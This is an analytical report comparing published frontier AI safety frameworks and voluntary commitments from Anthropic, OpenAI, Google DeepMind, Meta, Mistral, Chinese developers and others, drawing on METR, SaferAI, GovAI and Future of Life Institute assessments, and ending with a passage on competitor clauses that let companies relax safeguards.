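If the later companies worked mainly from Anthropic's policy, their frameworks should share details with it that the other frameworks lack. METR's comparison of the twelve documents lets us check a few of these details.

The biological threshold set by G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, is closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. A model reaches G42's threshold if it helps someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a weapon, or makes it easier to design much more damaging new ones. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model "high" if it helped someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Anthropic's equivalent threshold refers to people with an undergraduate science degree, and help with novel weapons falls under a separate, higher level.

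The rest of G42's structure is closer to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. It has numbered levels of protection for deployment and for security, and it promises to define a more advanced threshold once a model reaches the current one. Anthropic likewise left its higher levels largely undefined until it better understood what they would involve. G42 also commits to an annual external review that will compare its practices with "industry standards", so it plans to keep watching what other developers do.

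Amazon's framework covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covers the same three areas, although Anthropic had set no formal threshold for cyber operations. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and would have had good reason to read its policy closely. But Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" looks like a blend of Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" and the "Capability Thresholds" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon applies safeguards when tests demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold, whereas Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 without such proof.

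Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks match most closely. Both use the levels low, medium, high and critical, and their definitions of these levels for CBRN weapons rise in nearly the same steps.

| Level | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Helps an existing expert develop a known threat |
| High | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or someone with basic training to create a threat | Gives an expert meaningful help with a novel threat, or a medium-skilled person with a known one |
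| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone to create a known one | Gives an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |

Microsoft and OpenAI are unlikely to have arrived at this scale separately. METR's proposal did not prescribe it, and Anthropic did not use it. The two companies had been reviewing models together since GPT-4 and may have developed the scale through that work, or Microsoft may have taken it from OpenAI's published document. Either way, the clearest textual borrowing among these followers is between two business partners and does not involve Anthropic.

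Similar wording elsewhere is weaker evidence of copying, because companies writing in early 2025 could have produced something that resembled Anthropic's policy without reading it. In August 2024, METR had published a summary of the features common to the first three frameworks, with excerpts. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members included Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, had also issued a brief on the components of a framework.

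### How much did Anthropic cause?

GovAI states that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. GovAI's researchers follow these documents closely, so their judgement deserves some weight, but they do not name the companies or explain how they know. Anthropic also claims that its example influenced other companies, but its evidence is mainly the order of events, and it has an interest in believing this.

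The order of events does not distinguish Anthropic's influence from METR's or the British government's, since all three were promoting the idea in the same few weeks of 2023. OpenAI would probably have published some framework anyway, given its earlier board with Microsoft, its work with METR's parent organisation and its commitments to the White House. Anthropic may have hastened it, since a competitor's finished policy is harder to ignore than a non-profit's proposal. For Google DeepMind, the eight-month gap and the long list of sources are consistent with several influences at once.

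The Seoul deadline best explains when the later followers published their frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had well over a year to follow Anthropic's example, but published only when they had promised to. But the deadline does not explain why governments asked for such frameworks. By May 2024, three leading developers, starting with Anthropic, had set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and said what they would do on reaching them. In the Seoul commitments, governments asked other companies to do much the same. Anthropic therefore probably influenced the later frameworks, but more through governments and shared templates than directly.

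Anthropic also planned to use evidence that one of its models had reached a dangerous threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. It reported in 2026 that this had mostly failed, because its test results were ambiguous and gave it a weak case for asking rivals to respond. GovAI noted that the new policy of Anthropic, which published the first framework, also commits the company to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

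## Which commitments were copied, and which were left out?

METR has checked all twelve published frameworks for nine elements, most recently in December 2025. Every company describes safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updating its framework. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full capability when they test it.

| Element | First three companies | Nine later companies | All twelve |
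|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Accountability | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Process for updates | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Eliciting full capability | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 27 of 27 | 62 of 81 | 89 of 108 |

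The frameworks therefore contain 82% of the possible entries. All 19 gaps are in the later documents, which average 6.9 elements each. Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine, Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and NVIDIA five, and Cohere four. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have perfect scores largely because METR drew up its list in 2024 from what those three had in common. The table is a fair test of how closely later companies resemble the leaders, but it leaves out anything useful that a follower added.

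Some commitments were left out because they are hard to keep. Halting a training run can set a company back by months. Eliciting a model's full capability takes skilled staff and can only make the model look more dangerous. Followers left out these two elements most often, as one would expect if they mainly copied what was easy. Protecting weights is expensive, yet eight of the nine followers promise it, probably because the weights are valuable property they would guard anyway.

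A company with weaker models also has less reason to plan for dangerous ones, which may be why Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere include fewer of the nine elements. But G42 includes all nine even though it is not among the leaders in capability, and xAI, which competes with the leaders, includes only six.

According to METR's list of the threats each framework covers, eleven of the twelve mention biological or chemical weapons, but only six treat automated AI research as a separate threat. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, but adds that methods for assessing autonomous behaviour are still evolving. Followers seem to have copied commitments most readily on dangers for which the leaders already had tests to offer.

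METR's table records whether a policy includes an element, not how strong that element is, so three companies get the same credit for different rules on when to test a model. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model needed full testing after roughly a fourfold increase in computing power, adjusted for better methods, or after six months of other improvements. Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Google DeepMind retests a model when it has "meaningful new capabilities", which leaves the timing to the company's judgement.

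METR also credits xAI with a capability threshold, although the rule it quotes does not measure capability. xAI will release a model if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model able to explain how to make a weapon could still pass by refusing to do so.

### One promise in four versions

Promises to halt development can differ greatly even when they share the same entry in a comparison. Under Anthropic's original policy, as GovAI describes it, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next safety level.

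By May 2025 Anthropic had set this out in more detail. If a model needed stronger security than the company could provide at once, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, Anthropic would delete the model's weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place and it had established that the security was sufficient. An outsider could tell what should start and end a pause, but Anthropic would judge whether those conditions had been met.

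G42's version is much shorter but has the same structure. If the company cannot protect a model adequately against misuse, it must restrict deployment. If it cannot secure the model against theft, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused". Anthropic's policy also ties the pause in training to security, since a model can be stolen even if it is never released. G42 does not say what would count as being unable to reach the required level, or who would decide.

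Meta's 2025 framework sets a different condition, promising to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its listed routes to catastrophe and the company could not reduce the risk. The promise might never apply if a rival's model could already help with the same attack, because Meta's model would not uniquely enable it. Even when the promise did apply, Meta would first investigate whether an attacker would still face other obstacles to causing the catastrophe. If it found some, it would add new scenarios to its framework and assess the model again, which could allow development to resume without any new safeguard.

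NVIDIA's commitment to pause development is a single clause. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's approach as early detection of risks together with "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". NVIDIA gives its risk teams the authority to intervene in development schedules, so they could act on the clause. But because the paper doesn't define "necessary", it would be very hard to show that the company had broken it.

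METR counts all four as conditions for halting development. Without NVIDIA, only four of the nine later companies (G42, Meta, Microsoft and Magic) promise to stop development under a stated condition.

### How strong are the commitments?

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, tried to measure what METR's table leaves out. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scores the same twelve companies' documents on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A company scores 0% on a criterion its framework does not mention, 25% on one it partially addresses, and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency.

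| Company | METR's elements, out of 9 | SaferAI's overall score | SaferAI's governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 18% |
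| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% |

The median overall score is 18%. The first three companies average 29% and the nine later ones 16%, so the later companies' commitments are considerably weaker on average. Companies with more of METR's elements don't necessarily score much higher. Microsoft has all nine and scores only two points more than NVIDIA, which has five. METR also credits nine companies with saying when they will run evaluations, but SaferAI gave seven of the twelve 10% or less on much the same question. At least four companies therefore received credit from METR but scored 10% or less with SaferAI.

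SaferAI also calculated that a hypothetical company would score 54%, three times the median, if it took the best commitment on each criterion from any of the twelve companies. Companies could therefore write much stronger frameworks by copying one another. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best version comes from outside the five companies that SaferAI treats as leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Amazon, for instance, gives the most detailed account of how it protects model weights and names the encryption standards it uses. Followers have evidently improved on some of the leaders' commitments, although a company whose models are far from dangerous can promise a lot at little risk.

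There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their safety practices, so low marks are unsurprising. It graded only the written frameworks, so a company's score may be higher or lower than its actual practices deserve. The study also has some conflicts of interest, which it partly discloses. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, and one of the study's authors had helped devise the standard behind the criteria.

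The scores also depend heavily on judgement. SaferAI gave xAI 50% on halting development, a joint top mark, for saying that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". G42, which says development "must be paused", got 25% or less. METR read the same xAI document and found no condition for halting development. Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean little, but the gap between Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8% is too wide to dismiss as a matter of judgement.

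### Why governance has the widest gap

METR found accountability in all twelve frameworks, but the gap SaferAI found between typical and best practice was largest in governance. The median governance score is 20%, while a company that adopted the best existing commitments would score 75%. For risk analysis, the figures are 17% and 39%.

SaferAI's explanation is that governance practices are easier to borrow than methods of risk analysis. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and an AI company can adopt these without a scientific breakthrough. Nobody has a similarly established way to calculate how likely a new model is to cause a catastrophe. On this view, companies are failing to adopt governance practices that already exist, while good methods of risk analysis may still have to be invented.

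The 75% figure is high partly because different companies have adopted different practices. G42 has a committee of senior managers to oversee its most advanced models, OpenAI and Naver give a board committee a clear role, and Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Officer. But most companies have none of these, and seven of the twelve score zero on internal audit. When one company describes a practice well and the rest leave it out, the best score for that practice is high but the median is low.

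Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model. They were much less likely to commit to independent checks on that decision. Cost probably doesn't explain the difference, since a risk committee costs far less than a trial of whether a model helps people plan a biological attack. One possible reason is that executives approve the frameworks, and independent checks limit what executives can do. Meyer and Rowan's account of adoption for show would also predict this reluctance to be inspected. A more innocent possibility is that large companies such as Amazon already have auditors and did not think to mention them.

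### Two companies that chose other risks

In METR's table, Cohere, NVIDIA and Naver seem to follow the leading developers least closely. Cohere and NVIDIA deliberately departed from the leaders' approach, each for reasons connected with its business.

Cohere (2025) sells AI to organisations such as banks and public services, often for use on the customer's own computers. It rates possible harms by how likely and severe they would be in that setting. It rates discrimination, for example when a model summarises job applications, high on both. It considers malware and child sexual exploitation severe but unlikely, because employers usually control how staff may use their internal tools.

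Cohere considered adopting thresholds for catastrophic risks but declined. It argued in February 2025 that research on these dangers was immature, and that studies of biological risk looked only at access to information and did not systematically compare AI models with the internet. Three months later, Anthropic published a trial of Opus 4 that addressed part of this criticism, since its control group had internet access. However, the trial tested written plans, not laboratory work.

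NVIDIA, which makes models for uses including robots, cars and shops, wrote that it was not developing frontier models. Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence, so most of the leaders' own products would not qualify either. NVIDIA first rates each model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest rating determines how much oversight the model gets. Intended use matters because software that detects objects carries less risk in a shop than in an operating theatre. Moving a product from transport to defence raises its rating from 3 to 4, so the head of a business unit must approve it. A frontier model would rate 5 and need approval from an independent committee.

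A more detailed assessment then scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

Risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Each factor runs from 1 to 4, and a hazard that is harder to detect or predict scores higher on observability. In NVIDIA's example, blocking harmful prompts, limiting request rates and watermarking the output cut the score for disinformation from 49 to 5. The scores let engineers compare very different products. But NVIDIA calculates severity from how long a hazard lasts and how quickly it begins, and leaves out the number of people it would hurt. That omission may be tolerable when comparing faults in a warehouse robot, but it is a serious flaw in a method also meant to cover weapons of mass destruction.

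There is a good case that both companies adapted sensibly. A bank that buys Cohere's software has more reason to worry about leaked data or an unlawful hiring decision than about a pandemic. Copying Anthropic's biological threshold without running the tests would have gained Cohere an entry in METR's table without making anyone safer. NVIDIA had certainly looked at the alternatives, since its document cites METR's comparison and SaferAI's earlier work on rating companies. The document also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the hazards of any future frontier model. NVIDIA's governance score of 23% is nearly twice Google DeepMind's, partly because it plans regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger.

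The argument is weaker for Cohere. When customers run its models privately, Cohere has no access to their data and relies on them to monitor for misuse, so it rates some severe harms as unlikely because of controls it cannot observe. Its rule for releasing a model is also poorly suited to catastrophic risk. Cohere considers a new model acceptable if tests show no significant regression from earlier versions in performance or security. A model that had become much better at biology would pass as an improvement, although the same result would be a warning under a capability threshold.

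Cohere had also signed the Seoul commitments, which asked companies to set thresholds for severe risks. Its framework may suit its customers well, but it does not set the thresholds the company agreed to. Cohere could have kept its list of business risks and added a cheap screening test for dangerous capabilities, with fuller testing only if a model did unexpectedly well.

### Frameworks revised since the comparison

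Several of the documents behind these comparisons are out of date. METR's index shows that Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and has revised the new one four times since, most recently in July. The new policy omits the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do, so METR's entry for Anthropic under halting development refers to a text no longer in force. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but so is any company that never made the promise.

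Meta has replaced its framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which adds loss of control to the chemical, biological and cyber risks that the earlier one covered. Meta has moved closer to the other leading developers, at least on that point.

OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or reaching the framework's "Critical" thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Under the 2025 version, OpenAI had to halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened safeguards and prepared the new version.

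## Do followers do what they promised?

Most safety frameworks are too new for researchers to have studied closely whether companies keep them, but the White House's voluntary commitments have a longer record. Seven leading developers accepted these eight commitments on product safety, security and public trust in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

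### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had done since making the commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

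The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies that signed earlier generally did better.

| Date of signing | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

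Apple had only five months to produce evidence, but both larger groups had more than 15, so extra time probably explains little of the gap between them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for what the first group already did. Inflection's result supports this. The company signed in July 2023 alongside much larger companies but scored 37%, below the second group's average. The other six early signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024 and averaged 74%, against 41% for the ten companies outside it. Signing early seems to have mattered less than being a large developer near the frontier.

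The White House also changed the scope of the commitments when the second group signed. In July 2023, they covered only models more powerful than every released model, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company with weaker models could have signed and had no obligations until it surpassed the leaders. From September, the commitments covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. This gave every company something to do, but it also applied promises designed for frontier developers to firms that trained much weaker models or hardly trained any.

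The poor fit is clearest in the commitment to protect model weights, which had the lowest scores. The study's abstract gives an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero. The detailed results give 23% because they give Palantir full marks, while the text lists it among the zeros. Some of the companies at zero have few weights of their own to protect. Others may have good security but prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. The need for secrecy can't excuse all of them, though, since at least one company documented each of the practices the researchers looked for.

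High scores can also mislead. The commitment on watermarking and tracing AI-generated media averaged 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images automatically received full marks. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps market them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations.

Companies sometimes claimed credit that Wang and colleagues did not give them. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not say that it covered AI systems. Meta counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with governments and other companies, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure.

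The study counts only what companies chose to publish, so a company may score low because it didn't disclose what it did, rather than because it broke a promise. It also doesn't compare the companies' conduct before and after they signed, so one that changed nothing could still score high.

### Who kept the Seoul promise

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, and twelve of the twenty signatories have now published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The other two are IBM and Samsung, whose partial documents METR does not count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu in June 2026.

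Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries (Cohere, G42 and Naver). California's law can't explain the difference, because all nine American companies had published before the state passed it. Pressure from rivals, staff and journalists in the United States is a likelier reason, though Naver and G42 published without it.

NVIDIA published a framework even though it said it had no frontier models. This weakens any argument that a company without frontier models has nothing to write a framework about.

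The signatories also have to carry out what they publish. In its entries on the Seoul commitments, two years after the summit, the Index describes the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. These descriptions rely heavily on the companies' own accounts, which the Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may also define "implemented" more strictly than Meta does.

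### Grades for leaders and followers

The July 2026 edition of the Index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, without using fixed weights for the indicators. Each company's overall score is the average across the six areas, with an A+ worth 4.3 and an F worth 0.

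| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

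The three leaders average 2.3, and the six others average 0.75. Meta is the most encouraging example among the followers. It rose from sixth place to fourth after running more internal and external tests, and its bug bounty now covers catastrophic risks.

xAI fell from fourth to seventh, behind two Chinese companies that have no framework at all. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. That may be slightly harsh, since xAI's 2025 framework did make release depend on how often a model answered restricted questions. But the reviewers clearly thought that having a framework had done little for xAI's safety.

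The leaders also have gaps. According to the Index, no company ran a controlled trial of human uplift on the flagship model under review, although Anthropic had done so for Opus 4 a year earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that outside testers finished only after the model had been broadly used inside the company. The reviewers also criticised all three leaders and Meta for weakening their pause commitments.

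The grades are imperfect evidence because two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reasonably decline both and still test its models well. However, Wang and colleagues, using a different method and earlier evidence, also placed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta.

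Both studies depend on disclosure, so high scores might just reflect how much a company publishes. But the leaders don't always publish most. On the White House commitment to report publicly on models, Anthropic scored 100%, while OpenAI scored 71%, below IBM and NVIDIA at 86% and the same as Cohere, whose framework contains the fewest of METR's elements. OpenAI led that study overall because it did well on other commitments, including testing its models for dangerous behaviour and sharing information with the government.

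### Mistral

Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the Index. It told the news agency AFP that the ranking penalises open-weight models, according to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. Mistral argued that businesses using such models decide how to deploy them and can build the safety controls they need. It added that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that the company had not even answered the questionnaire.

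Mistral has a point about some indicators, because a developer cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers. But Mistral still decides whether to release the weights, and a framework could state which test results would lead it to withhold them. The three Chinese companies in the Index also publish open-weight models, and all three scored higher than Mistral.

Mistral has behaved better than its grade might suggest. When it introduced Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026, it said that cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities were testing a less restricted version before the weights came out. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reported that the company published the weights on 29 October and acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier. By Mistral's own measurements, the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks.

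This resembles the testing that a framework would require, but before the testing was over, Mistral had already promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Under an if-then commitment, the release would depend on the results. Mistral may have been ready to break its promise if the testers had found something alarming, but without a published threshold, nobody outside the company can know what would have counted as alarming.

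Mistral's lack of a published policy matters more now than when it signed the Seoul commitments. The company reports that Large 4 is among the world's top five models on an independent index of cybersecurity skills. It also presents as an advantage that Large 4 will reproduce real software vulnerabilities, while Claude and GPT models refuse. Defenders do need to reproduce flaws to fix them, and a refusal during an attack could be harmful. This is a serious argument for a different safeguard, but it doesn't justify having no published policy.

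Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, seems unlikely to imitate his American rivals, though he objects less to safeguards than to following those companies' example. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that the American safety debate has served to hide some competitors' failings. He spoke the day after OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had missed its safety standards. Mensch accepts that AI agents can behave unexpectedly and need containing, and Mistral gives its business customers tools to monitor them.

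Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for a safety framework for models that pose systemic risk. Mistral does not say in its documents whether Large 4 poses such a risk. If it does, Mistral may have a framework that regulators can see but the public cannot. That would be useful for safety, but Mistral would still not have kept its Seoul promise.

### Chinese developers and the state

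*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) confirms that none of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, has published a framework. A common defence is that Chinese developers have less need for rules of their own because they answer to the state. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. This gives the government more power over a launch than any voluntary framework would.

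The assessments mostly cover different dangers, though. A 2025 national standard lists 31 risks in areas such as prohibited content, discrimination, unfair commercial behaviour and reliability. A model could pass on all of them and still help someone make a biological weapon. China's national AI Safety Governance Framework does discuss weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is non-binding guidance. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called leaving catastrophic risks entirely to the government "complete passivity".

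The state has begun to test for some of these dangers itself. A government-affiliated research institute evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model, which is close to the uplift that Western frameworks try to measure.

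Chinese institutions have adopted more of the structure of a safety framework than the companies have. In July 2025 the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework that they hoped other developers would use. It is in effect an if-then commitment. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protections and more oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release. The document sets these lines for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and it names public benchmarks for testing biological knowledge.

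Industry bodies have spread looser promises. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Baidu, ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under China's state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by having people attack them to find weaknesses. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. Alibaba and DeepSeek never joined the Seoul commitments, but they made similar promises through the alliance.

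It is hard to tell how well the companies have kept these pledges. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. That is a poor record, but the White House signatories have a similar one, with five of sixteen having reported safety evaluations by the end of 2024. The two counts use different definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many developers outside China also don't report test results.

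Companies that publish little may still be doing safety work. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without publishing the results. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, which xAI and Mistral did not. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, was also the only head of the nine companies in the Index to sign the letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. Z.ai's lack of a framework is therefore unlikely to be due to indifference. The company may see little benefit in publishing detailed thresholds when its regulator has not asked for them.

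### Practices that spread without a pledge

Companies may copy a useful practice without ever promising to. System cards are a partial example, although the White House signatories had agreed to some public reporting. Since OpenAI published its card for GPT-4, some form of model documentation has become normal. Mistral issued a model card with Large 4 that describes the model's design and how to run it. The safety evaluations that made the early system cards valuable have spread much less widely, as the counts of five in sixteen and three in thirteen indicate. Google DeepMind publishes evaluations, but the Index rates its model cards as less detailed than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

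Another practice is to publish a specification of how a model should behave, including what it should refuse and whose instructions take priority. Anthropic has published such principles since 2023 and OpenAI since 2024. OpenAI gave up the copyright on its specification, so a rival could lawfully copy all of it. By June 2026, none of the other seven companies in the Index had published a detailed specification, though Meta had promised one. Writing a specification costs little compared with securing a data centre, but it gives critics a standard to hold the model to, which may be enough to deter companies.

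Filters that block help with biological weapons have probably spread further, if Anthropic is right that other companies have introduced ones like its own. Those companies had good reasons to add them regardless of what Anthropic did, since a single attack carried out with a chatbot's help could ruin the chatbot's developer. The filters run on the developer's servers, so Mistral and the Chinese developers could filter the services they host, but not copies of their open-weight models that people download and run elsewhere.

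Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that agreed, through the Frontier Model Forum, to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that members had done so, but it did not say which companies took part or what they had shared. There are sensible security reasons for withholding these details, but their absence makes one of the more promising forms of cooperation almost impossible for outsiders to assess.

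### How much adoption is symbolic?

Seventeen companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Seoul commitments. Eight of them have not published the kind of framework they promised, although IBM and Samsung have taken some steps towards one. xAI has published a framework, but the Index's reviewers considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Adoption by these nine companies looks largely symbolic.

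Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have done considerably more. Each could document at least two thirds of the White House indicators, and Meta has since expanded its testing. The other five, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA, have published frameworks, but neither study tests whether the companies follow them. Wang and colleagues scored Cohere and NVIDIA, but on evidence from before either company had a framework. Adoption is mostly symbolic at between half and four fifths of the followers, depending on how those five behave.

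This estimate counts companies that made a public promise but did not visibly keep it, so it probably overstates how many are careless. For example, Mistral had outsiders test its most capable model, and DeepSeek seems to have run dangerous-capability tests in private. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft may also get too much credit, since large technology companies had security teams and bug bounties long before anyone asked them to make AI commitments.

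Even the companies that have done the most to keep their commitments have been slow to let outsiders check their work. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the US government, through agreements that gave its AI Safety Institute access to their models. In 2026 the Index found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, which is roughly what Meyer and Rowan would have expected.

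## Do companies also copy each other's retreats?

Some safety frameworks contain competitor clauses, which let a company lower its safeguards if a rival's are weaker. A retreat by one company can therefore lead directly to retreats by others.

### The clauses in six frameworks

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found explicit or implied clauses of this kind in at least six frameworks. All of them rely on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Measuring marginal risk is often sensible, as when Anthropic compared the help people got from Opus 4 with what they could find on the internet. A competitor clause instead compares the model with a rival's, which is unusual in other industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures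 because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Anthropic's original policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened this exception to cover any developer that reached one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Within six months, the other five companies had provisions of their own.

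| Company | Provision dates from | How a rival's model could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Anthropic might lower the safeguards it requires |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Adopting its protocols might depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if an attack could not happen without it |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Added danger is measured against existing tools, including open-weight models |
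| Amazon | February 2025 | Added danger is measured against existing tools, which might include rival models |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | OpenAI could adjust its safeguards under strict conditions |

OpenAI's conditions are the most detailed. It must rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove that it is. Even with these conditions, the policy was a large step back. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing one with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar model.

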